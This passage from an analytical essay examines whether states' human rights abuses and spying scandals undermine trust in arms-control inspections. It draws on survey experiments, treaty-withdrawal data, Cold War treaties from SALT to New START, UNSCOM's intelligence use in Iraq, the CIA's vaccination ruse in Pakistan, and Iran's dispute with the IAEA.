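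The Turkish vote is a closer parallel to an inspection treaty than the statistics are, because it concerned letting a foreign state's personnel onto military sites. It suggests that a legislature can reject an agreement even when V, the value of signing, is well above zero for the government. But the Turks were objecting to a war in a neighboring country, and a few dozen inspectors would probably attract far less attention. If so, the small and fragile result for immunity agreements is the better guide to inspection treaties.

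Goldsmith and Horiuchi did not measure rights violations. Someone might have thought American policy bad for Turkey because of Guantánamo, trade, or the Kurds in northern Iraq. They suggested that people who admire American values such as respect for human rights might for that reason turn against a policy like the detentions at Guantánamo. If so, a violation would do more damage to a government known for preaching about rights, but they left this idea for others to test. They also found no significant difference between democracies and other systems, though with so few countries they could easily have missed a real one.

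### What people infer from abuse

Unlike cross-national comparisons, an experiment can isolate the effect of a country's rights record. In *Human Rights and Public Support for War* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described to people an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied its human rights record. People were more willing to support an attack if the country violated human rights. They saw it as a greater threat and had fewer moral objections to attacking it.

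A later team repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 4,002 American adults. The scenario described a democracy half as strong as the United States, with little American trade, that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half the participants read that it imprisoned or tortured some of its citizens for their beliefs, and half read that it did not. The team also varied whether the country was an American ally. For a non-ally, support for bombing its nuclear sites was 38.3 percent if it respected rights and 46.9 percent if it violated them. For an ally, the figures were 33.8 and 46.4 percent. On average, the violation raised support by 10.6 percentage points, and the difference between allies and non-allies was small enough to be chance.

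Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random and told everyone that the country was a democracy, neither democracy nor power can explain the result. It is good evidence that many Americans infer danger abroad from cruelty at home, as Reagan did, but not that the inference is correct. Some of the 10.6 points may also come not from distrust but from participants who thought the country no more dangerous and simply felt less reluctant to bomb a government that tortures people.

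It is also hard to say what these participants would have thought of a treaty. A person who considers a country dangerous might want more inspectors there and still refuse to let its inspectors into American bases. The scenario described open abuse, which is weak evidence of skill at deception, and it did not mention spying on foreigners. Most importantly for a powerful state worried about its own record, the participants were Americans judging another country.

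A powerful state's friends may judge it less harshly. Schwartz (2024) disputes the common assumption among policymakers that a state's allies and partners would strongly disapprove if it used nuclear weapons. He draws partly on people's well-known bias toward their own group and partly on a psychological theory that people often see violence they support as morally right. If allies would tolerate nuclear use, a surveillance scandal might do very little damage to a state's standing with them. Mercer's argument about how people explain a friend's bad behavior supports the same expectation.

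The American participants, by contrast, judged an ally's torture about as severely as a stranger's. One possible explanation is that torturing one's own dissidents does nothing to help an ally, whereas a strike on a common enemy might. However, Zarpli (2024) found that citizens were less willing to support sanctions over human rights violations when the offender was a strategic partner. We can learn little from these findings about rivals, who sign the arms treaties that need the most checking and have no friendship to make them lenient.

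### Damage from one agreement to another

Downs and Jones expected a breach to affect mainly similar agreements, while Guzman expected some damage to all agreements, with less damage to less similar ones. The best data on the question concern states that leave treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) found that withdrawing from a treaty harms later cooperation in the same field, whether that is security, economics, human rights or the environment. The damage also spreads between fields, and it spreads further when the withdrawal has larger material consequences.

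The study uses an original dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations. Schmidt argues that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. All states can see the withdrawal, but they react to it very differently. Schmidt proposes that governments learn mostly from what happens to them, so withdrawing damages a state's relations with the treaty partners it abandoned. Under a simple theory of general reputation, all observers would think less of the state.

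This result does not fit either of the older theories neatly, because in Schmidt's account who was hurt and how badly matter, not how similar the issues are. By the same reasoning, unlawful spying on foreigners would damage a state's credibility in the countries where the victims live, and much less elsewhere. A government that abused only its own citizens would lose little credibility this way, because no treaty partner would have suffered.

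That application is an extrapolation. Withdrawal is public and often lawful, and a state that gives notice and leaves has been open about it, unlike one caught running a secret program. Withdrawal also isn't random. A new government that dislikes international commitments may leave one treaty and then decline to join others, so its agreements with old partners would fall in number even if they trusted it completely. Schmidt's account of the partners' reaction is plausible, but ratification requires both governments to be willing, so a drop in ratifications does not by itself show which one lost interest.

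In separate work, Schmidt found that a withdrawal leads to more reforms in the treaty that lost a member but fewer in similar treaties with comparable memberships. The second effect is larger, so withdrawals slow the making of international law overall. Arms-control agreements often need new rules as weapons change. If the finding holds for them, a state that withdraws from one agreement could make it harder to strengthen inspections in another.

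The argument that a breach can mark a state as a security threat rests on selected historical cases rather than a statistical test. According to the legal scholar Andrew Blandford, states that violated security commitments have faced opposing alliances, rivals that armed themselves, and governments that refused them informal cooperation. Because the cases were selected, they cannot show how often violators escaped these consequences. Rivals also have obvious reasons to fear breaches of security commitments, so the cases give little support to the idea that breaching a privacy law would have the same effect, unless the rival was the one under surveillance.

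### The missing measurement

None of these studies uses a government's willingness to accept inspectors as its outcome variable. They are most useful for estimating q, since the war studies and the experiments both concern how dangerous an abusive state is, or seems to be. They provide no estimate of m, the variable whose increase did the most lasting damage in the worked example, because neither a war record nor a count of ratified treaties shows how a state's inspectors behave inside a foreign base.

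A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe a treaty that lets a foreign state's inspectors visit military sites, then tell some participants that the state has a clean record and others that it had unlawfully spied on its own citizens, or on foreigners. Participants would then say whether they would accept the treaty and how much access they would allow. If about half would accept the treaty anyway, detecting an effect of 10 percentage points would take roughly 400 people for each version of the story, by the usual statistical standards. An effect of 5 points would take about 1,600. Officials who negotiate or approve such treaties would be more informative than the general public, but recruiting that many would be difficult.

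The effect is harder to study with cross-national statistics. Researchers would need to compare how much inspection governments accepted from states with good and bad records, allowing for power, alliances and the weapons involved. Multilateral treaties help little because they generally apply the same checks to everyone. Few treaties let rivals inspect each other directly, and the most important ones were between Washington and Moscow. The data would also leave out proposals that a government rejected in private or that nobody made because refusal was certain. With so few cases, the record of what negotiators feared and what they eventually accepted is likely to be more informative than more statistical analysis.

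## Arms control with governments that abused their own citizens

When Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on strategic nuclear arms in May 1972, the Soviet authorities were sending dissidents to labor camps and psychiatric hospitals. The United States later signed several more arms treaties with the same government, including one under Ronald Reagan. If Reagan was right that a state breaking its word to its own people cannot keep its word to foreigners, these agreements were reckless. But the treaties differed greatly in how much each side had to trust the other.

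| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers and missile defense sites | Satellites and other national technical means | Little, because warheads had no limit |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | Launchers, including those for missiles with several warheads | The same, plus rules against hiding test data | That missiles carried no more warheads than the rules assumed |
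| INF (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, exchanged data, on-site inspections | That no secret stock existed, and that inspectors would not spy |
| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | The same, plus warhead inspections and shared test data | That inspectors would not spy |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads | Satellites, exchanged data, up to 18 inspections a year | That inspectors would not spy |

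### Treaties that satellites could check

SALT I consisted of two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defenses. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite, because silos, submarines and large radars are hard to hide. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal the weapons concerned, and they set up a permanent commission to discuss suspected breaches.

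Neither side admitted inspectors under SALT I, so neither had to weigh the risk that inspectors would misuse their access. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that undetected cheating would harm a state ten times as much as a working treaty would benefit it. If its satellites would detect 90 percent of cheating, it should sign when it thinks compliance is more likely than not. If they would detect 99 percent, it should sign even if it puts the chance of compliance at only 10 percent. An American president could therefore think very badly of the Soviet government and still find SALT I worth having.

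Relying on satellites meant that SALT I left out what they could not see. Both countries were learning to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, and the agreement did not limit these missiles. SIPRI quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who wrote that Nixon had told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning them. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. Mistrust therefore narrowed the agreement, although it may also have been an excuse to avoid a limit that Nixon did not want.

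Under SALT II, if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Each side could follow the other's tests by intercepting the radio signals that missiles sent back in flight, so the treaty prohibited encrypting signals needed for verification.

### Tying security to rights

Linkage means that progress on one issue depends on the other side's conduct on another. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, practiced it when he tied arms talks to Soviet behavior in Vietnam and the Middle East. Senator Henry Jackson wanted to extend it to Soviet behavior at home. The Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. It was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews who wanted to leave, and it put no conditions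 on arms treaties.

Kissinger opposed the amendment. He argued that private diplomacy had already raised Jewish emigration from about 400 people in 1968 to about 35,000 in 1973, and that a superpower would not publicly change its domestic rules on a rival's orders. He also thought that avoiding nuclear war was in America's interest whoever governed in Moscow, so withholding arms control as a punishment made little sense.

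The Soviet government rejected the amendment's terms in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. This fits Kissinger's prediction, though Congress had also capped export credits to the Soviet Union. Emigration passed 50,000 in 1979 and fell to around 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s, with the amendment in force throughout. Emigration seems to have depended more on the general state of US-Soviet relations than on the law.

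Sakharov urged Congress to pass the amendment in a 1973 open letter. He thought arms control with a closed society was dangerous for everyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Links Human Rights to Arms Cuts* (1987) reported that he told a Moscow peace forum in February 1987 that civil liberties were essential to the trust that arms agreements needed. But he evidently did not want every missile cut to wait until the Soviet Union was free, because at the same forum he attacked the Soviet "package", under which Moscow refused to cut its missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on his planned missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). *Pravda* reported his criticism of SDI but left out his main points.

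Kissinger's argument was about leverage, and he may well have been right that public pressure on a superpower tends to fail. But that does not rebut Sakharov's point that a closed state is harder to check.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 covered both human rights and security. The Soviet Union got the Western acceptance of Europe's postwar borders that it wanted, and it also signed commitments, none legally binding, on human rights and on advance notice of large military exercises. Krepon, in *Norm Building, National Sovereignty and Arms Control*, recalls that Jackson and Reagan accused President Ford of selling out Eastern Europe, and that the act later helped its peoples gain independence. Dissidents such as Orlov could also cite the act as an international promise.

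President Carter pressed the Soviet Union on rights and negotiated SALT II at the same time. He wrote to Sakharov soon after taking office in 1977, but said he would not make arms talks depend on rights. That March, Brezhnev rejected Carter's first proposal for deep cuts. Carter's rights campaign may have contributed, but the proposal also discarded limits Brezhnev had already agreed with Ford, which alone could explain the rejection. In July 1978, while a Soviet court was trying the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, Carter's secretary of state still met the Soviet foreign minister to work on the treaty.

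Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Krepon writes that its prospects in the Senate were already troubled and that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended them. Reagan resumed arms talks within two years of the invasion. On this record, Soviet repression made arms control harder to defend in Washington, but an attack on another country stopped it.

### How inspectors got into Soviet missile bases

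Before Gorbachev, Soviet negotiators usually treated inspection without disarmament as spying. At a Stockholm conference that had grown out of the Helsinki process, NATO proposed more openness. According to SIPRI, a Soviet military journal called the proposals "legitimized espionage". In September 1986, the Soviet Union agreed at the same conference to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on its European territory.

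In March 1987, the United States proposed strict inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive checks than Washington was prepared to accept, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). American officials now had to consider allowing Soviet inspectors into American factories. Senator Dale Bumpers said that this would require new legislation, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported, though the Pentagon disagreed. Washington later trimmed its plan. An American spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that cheating is easier to detect "if there are no missiles around".

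Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors checked the declared numbers, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits afterwards. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still built the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah.

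The timing suggests that political reform in Moscow helped. Gorbachev ended Sakharov's internal exile in December 1986, and in January a Communist Party meeting took up democratization. At the end of February he dropped the package that tied INF to SDI, and his radical proposals on inspection followed in late March. Savranskaya and Blanton's detailed account, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, notes that one historian credits Sakharov's speech with breaking the deadlock over the package. It gives more weight to a memorandum from Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev, who based his argument mainly on American politics and the approaching end of Reagan's term.

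However, the first inspections came before most of the political opening. American scientists began setting up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in July 1986, and the Stockholm agreement came two months later, while Sakharov was still in exile. The secret party report on his release, reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017), still described his work as subversive. The White House welcomed the release but said countless others remained in prison for their views.

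Gorbachev also had military and economic reasons to want the treaty. Soviet war planners had privately concluded in the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy their own advancing armies. Gorbachev called the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany "a gun pressed to our temple". He thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy.

Some of Gorbachev's methods were illiberal. Savranskaya and Blanton describe how he and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile that the army prized, while keeping the chief of the general staff out of the room. Officers who later objected faced threats of party discipline. In a more open system, the generals might have taken their case to the public or the legislature and won. This supports SIPRI's point that a centralized state may be the more reliable partner.

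The opening probably mattered most because it reduced what the Soviet Union had to hide. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a February 1987 proposal to show Americans a laser test site that the Pentagon portrayed as a threat to satellites. Party officials refused because visitors would see how old the equipment was. In 1989 they let the Americans in, and the physicist Frank von Hippel found "sort of a relic". As Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict, inspections became easier to accept once exposing weakness mattered less. Trust seems to have been a result of openness as much as a cause of it. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, thought the new Soviet position on verification had itself become a symbol of trust.

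START is a weaker counterexample to Reagan's claim, because the Soviet Union had freed most of its known political prisoners by the time the two sides signed the treaty in July 1991. But President Bush signed it even though Soviet troops had killed more than a dozen civilians in Lithuania that January.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In July 1983, American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. Koch, Scheber and Guthe point out in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) that American intelligence took a year or more after construction began to find it, although one of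 its buildings would eventually stand 270 feet tall.

Soviet delegates said the radar would track objects in space. The CIA concluded that it was for early warning and closed a gap in Soviet coverage, while Pentagon officials suspected preparations for a nationwide defense. Former Soviet officials later explained that a legal site at Norilsk would have meant building on permafrost at great expense. Hoffman found that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, admitted in an internal memo in December 1986 that the radar broke the treaty.

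Gorbachev offered several compromises, including turning the site into an international space center, but Washington insisted on demolition. He agreed without conditions in September 1989, and a month later Shevardnadze publicly called the radar a clear violation. Shevardnadze claimed the leadership had needed years to learn the truth, but in November 1987 he had signed a memo on how to negotiate over the radar.

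The United States discovered the radar before it could operate, without an inspector or an informant. The prospect of detection did not deter Soviet officials, who reportedly expected the Americans to find the radar and dismiss it as a technicality. Settling the dispute took six years of pressure and a new Soviet leadership. American allies accepted that the radar was illegal but doubted the larger charge about a nationwide defense. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, traces such doubts partly to the Reagan administration's failure to prove that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia.

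In March 1987, Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones. Nine months later he signed the INF Treaty, with its strong inspections, even though the Soviet Union had not taken down its radar at Krasnoyarsk, a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Koch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to break arms agreements. They chose all four of their cases because someone had cheated, so the sample cannot show how often authoritarian governments comply. One of the cheaters was also a democracy, Weimar Germany. Satellites could easily detect the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they could not expose the biological weapons program that the Soviet Union was hiding in the same years.

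### Leaving an agreement

The United States took a similar approach with Iran. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Human Rights and Denuclearization* (2009) observed that the United States criticized abuses in Iran and North Korea but typically kept them out of nuclear talks. Former ambassador Thomas Pickering wanted to include human rights in the talks because more subjects would give negotiators more to trade.

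The nuclear deal that Iran made with the United States and five other powers in 2015 did not cover human rights. Iran was then executing more people than any country except China. It nonetheless agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. International inspectors gained daily access to its enrichment sites and the right to monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mills over the long term. A procedure in the deal could settle disputes over access to undeclared sites in 24 days. The United States lifted its nuclear-related sanctions but kept those it had imposed over human rights.

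President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. He objected to the limits' expiry dates and to Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. Repression inside Iran played little part in his case for leaving. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later restricted the inspectors.

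Iran had already shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and filled a reactor core with concrete when Washington left the nuclear deal. Better verification could not have protected Iran, because Washington left openly rather than cheating in secret. In talks on reviving the deal, which began in 2021, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the Biden administration said it could not give one. Improving America's treatment of prisoners or its surveillance laws would not have met that demand, so the damage to American credibility came from the exit.

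Withdrawing from a treaty does not always prevent the next agreement. The United States gave lawful notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty five months later. But one day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. This fits Schmidt's finding that withdrawal harms later cooperation in the same field. The end of the INF Treaty in 2019 is harder to interpret because the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, so any later distrust could come from the violation, the withdrawal or both.

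### New START without inspectors

When Russia signed New START in 2010, the world already knew about Guantánamo, the CIA's secret prisons and the warrantless wiretapping of Americans. Russia still agreed to admit American inspectors. This is some evidence that a powerful democracy's violations don't necessarily stop a rival from accepting its inspectors, at least when the two countries have decades of practice and inspect each other.

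Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported. In August 2022, Russia formally closed its sites to them. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), Russia said Western sanctions, flight bans and visa problems kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. He said he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases.

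Those reasons may have been partly a pretext. Taken at face value, they concern whether the United States could be trusted as an inspector, because a government helping to attack a base might use an inspection to choose targets. The dispute was about the war, not about how the United States treated its own citizens.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no inspections, data exchanges or binding limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, a period that would have ended in August. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

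The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but neither can check how many warheads the other's missiles carry. In NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, the researcher Mackenzie Knight-Boyle warned that each might load hundreds more warheads out of fear that the other was doing so. The two countries now have roughly the same means of verification as under SALT I, but without its limits or its promise not to interfere with satellites.

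## Inspections and aid programs used as cover for spying

When Russia explained why it was keeping American inspectors out of its bases, it implied that they might help choose targets, though nobody showed that an inspector had done so. In Iraq in the 1990s, the United States secretly used an international inspection body to collect intelligence for itself. The CIA later used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover while it hunted for Osama bin Laden. Both operations became public, and such exposure may lead to refusal or tighter rules for the next people who ask for access, even if they had no part in the spying.

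### What the inspectors in Iraq could do

The ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to find and destroy them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear work. No state negotiating as an equal would have agreed to all of UNSCOM's powers. According to a United Nations history of the commission, its inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy any record, interview people and send samples abroad. They could also photograph Iraq from the air, install monitoring equipment and communicate freely by radio and satellite.

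UNSCOM relied on governments for most of its resources. It spent about $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments contributed aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice as much. UNSCOM's former spokesman recalled in a United Nations oral history that governments supplied the professional staff and the UN paid only for support staff. A technician servicing a UN camera in Baghdad could therefore be working for the American government.

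Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In April 1991 it declared that it had no biological weapons program, according to the United Nations chronology *UNSCOM*, and it hid the full program until 1995. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists two 1997 resolutions in which the Security Council condemned Iraq's repeated refusals of access. Iraq stopped inspections on August 5, 1998, and the monitoring of known sites on October 31.

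### The disclosures of 1999

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on December 16, 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Three weeks later, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped Washington choose targets for the strikes. The newspapers relied on sources in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

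The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying it had installed equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. American officials reportedly gave the portions relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. The officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between the two kinds of intelligence, saying the units that guarded its banned weapons also guarded its president.

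That defense is partly convincing, because anyone who listened to those units for news of hidden weapons would also learn how they protected Saddam Hussein. But the United States did not have to keep what it learned about him.

UNSCOM knew about some of the eavesdropping and took part in it. Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) summarized the American position as admitting the bugging but saying it was done only to help the UN find weapons. Time also reported that Scott Ritter, a leading American inspector, had persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks.

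The Washington Post published a more damaging report on March 2, 1999, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It cited unnamed American officials who said that American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and had hidden antennas inside it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The interception had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all denied knowing about it. They also worried that such charges would make future arms agreements harder to verify.

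CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether Washington had kept the commission uninformed. Inter Press Service reported in 1999 that American officials had acknowledged that agents within UNSCOM planted listening devices. UN sources told the news service that the information the devices gathered was unrelated to disarmament.

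The United States almost certainly spied on Iraq through UNSCOM and kept material that went beyond the search for weapons. The evidence for the hidden antennas is good, though Washington never publicly confirmed the details. Ritter's further claims are weaker, and he did not prove all of them. He wrote that a team including nine CIA officials was in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organized it.

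Iraq had gone further for years and treated the inspectors in general as spies. In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors. But disarmament is unlikely to have been only a pretext for spying, given how much of it was achieved. UNSCOM accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 filled and empty chemical munitions.

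### How Iraq and the Security Council responded

The newspaper reports cannot have caused Iraq's ban on inspections, which came five months earlier. If Iraqi counterintelligence noticed the spying before the press did, the ban could partly have been a response to it. But spying cannot explain all of Iraq's obstruction. The warning shots came in June 1991, before the CIA's close work with UNSCOM, which Ritter dated to as early as 1992. After the December strikes, Iraq also said that it would discuss the return of monitors only once the UN had lifted its sanctions, a demand that better rules for inspectors would not have met.

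On the Security Council, Russia, France and China already wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring to prevent rearmament. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. According to Inter Press Service, diplomats said Russia was angry at Butler over his December report on Iraqi obstruction, which had prepared the way for the air strikes, and the spying reports further damaged his credibility. In February he announced that he would leave when his term ended in June. The disclosures seem to have strengthened these governments' case.

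The disclosures had a clearer effect on the rules for the next inspectors. The Council had asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how to restart the work in Iraq. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999) recommended a monitoring system that was stronger and harder for governments to exploit. Under this plan, the UN would employ more of the inspectors directly, set specifications for every monitoring device, including its power unit, and buy new technology independently. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would get none in return. In the earlier calculation's terms, the panel wanted to raise d, the chance of detecting cheating, while lowering m, the chance that inspectors would misuse their access.

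The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, saw this as a political bargain in which the intrusive inspections would appeal to the United States and Britain, while the other three permanent members of the Security Council would welcome the chance to move beyond UNSCOM.

In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with Russia, France and China abstaining. The United States strongly supported Ekeus to lead UNMOVIC, but the Council would not approve him (*Shifting Priorities*, Arms Control Today, 2000). It settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

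UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, and Iraqi oil sales paid for their work. They came under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Under a new intelligence rule, UNMOVIC could ask a government to clarify a tip but could not supply intelligence in return. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* connects this rule directly to the scandal.

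UNMOVIC probably lost some expertise and some American help because of these rules. *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a released set of Pentagon slides, describes a body that had lost knowledgeable inspectors and would be less effective for the same reason it would be more acceptable to other countries. It also warns that Washington might withhold sensitive intelligence from UNMOVIC. Ifft offered two explanations for why the United States failed to give UNMOVIC the incriminating evidence it had promised before the 2003 invasion. Either the United States released only part of what it had, or the evidence did not exist. Since nobody found the weapons afterwards, the second explanation seems more likely.

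The reforms did not persuade Iraq to cooperate either. It refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years, until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein still accused the inspectors of intelligence work.

### The vaccination campaign in Pakistan

Iraq's government had so many reasons to keep inspectors out that nobody can isolate the effect of the spying. The best measurement of this kind of damage comes from public health. In July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign in its search for him. A Pakistani doctor had offered hepatitis B vaccinations in Abbottabad, where the agency hoped to obtain DNA from children in the house it was watching. This gave the Taliban a true story to use against vaccines, which it had been trying to discredit since the early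 2000s.

In *In Vaccines We Trust?*, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) estimated how vaccination rates changed after the disclosure. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, they used a national household survey to compare children born before and after it. They also compared districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties, because they expected parents in districts with more support to be more receptive to the Taliban's message.

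Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Suppose vaccination fell from 70 to 65 percent in a district with little Islamist support and from 70 to 50 percent in a district with a lot. The 5-point fall in the first district represents the effect of causes common to both districts, such as a vaccine shortage. Subtracting it from the 20-point fall in the second district leaves 15 points as the estimated effect of the disclosure and the propaganda that followed.

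Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong support for Islamist parties relative to those with weak support. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann reported a fall of 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation increase in support. The two findings are consistent if the districts in the published comparison are about two standard deviations apart. The decline was larger among girls than boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

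The design misses any loss of trust that was equal across districts, so the national damage may have been greater than estimated. But if threats against vaccinators increased in the more Islamist districts at the same time, some of the decline may reflect fear or missed visits instead of distrust. The estimates also combine the effect of the CIA's deception with the effect of the Taliban's use of it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) argued that groups that want to spread mistrust can magnify the damage from such events. A government that wants to keep arms inspectors out could use an old spying scandal in the same way.

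The parents who refused vaccines were mostly turning away ordinary health workers, but they had no way to tell which vaccinators were helping the CIA. A government facing inspectors has a similar problem, but it can search their equipment, send escorts with them and use its own counterintelligence service. The size of the effect in Pakistan is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a government would react, but the effect is good evidence that one deception can damage trust in people who had no part in it.

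In May 2014 the White House promised not to repeat the practice. Lisa Monaco, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, wrote to the deans of American public health schools, who had complained about the ruse. She said the CIA would make no operational use of vaccination programs or their workers and would not exploit genetic material obtained through them. The agency's director had given that order in August 2013. The promise applied worldwide, but it did not cover other kinds of aid, and a later director could withdraw the order. Foreign health ministries were also given no way to check that the CIA was complying.

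### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Iran's dispute with the IAEA involves the same fear of spying, though no misuse of inspections has been proven. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported that the IAEA immediately asked to visit the damaged sites. Less than a week after the American attack, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the request showed malicious intent by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. Within days, President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones.

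Iranian officials claimed that confidential data about the country's nuclear sites and scientists had reached Israel through the IAEA. The agency denied the claim, and no independent investigation has confirmed it. Iran's safeguards agreement forbids the agency from passing inspection data to other governments, apart from what it reports through its governing bodies.

That exception matters because the agency's member states, including the United States and Israel, receive its reports on Iran. Journalists often see the reports too. AFP had one when it wrote the November 2026 story that Arab News carried as *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Some of what inspectors learn can therefore reach an attacker without anyone breaking a rule, although a published quantity of uranium is much less useful for targeting than the layout of a building.

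One facility shows why Iran might hesitate even if it believes the denial. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and that inspectors were due to visit the next day. The Israeli attack prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. If inspectors had visited a week earlier, the agency would have had the plant's location on file when the bombing began.

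A war can make inspections too dangerous to accept even if the inspectors are as honest as before. In the worked example, misuse of access would do the partner 4 units of harm, and the treaty was worth 0.2 to it before any disclosure. If bombers could act on stolen information within days, that harm might double to 8, and the treaty would then be worth −0.2 at the same probability of misuse.

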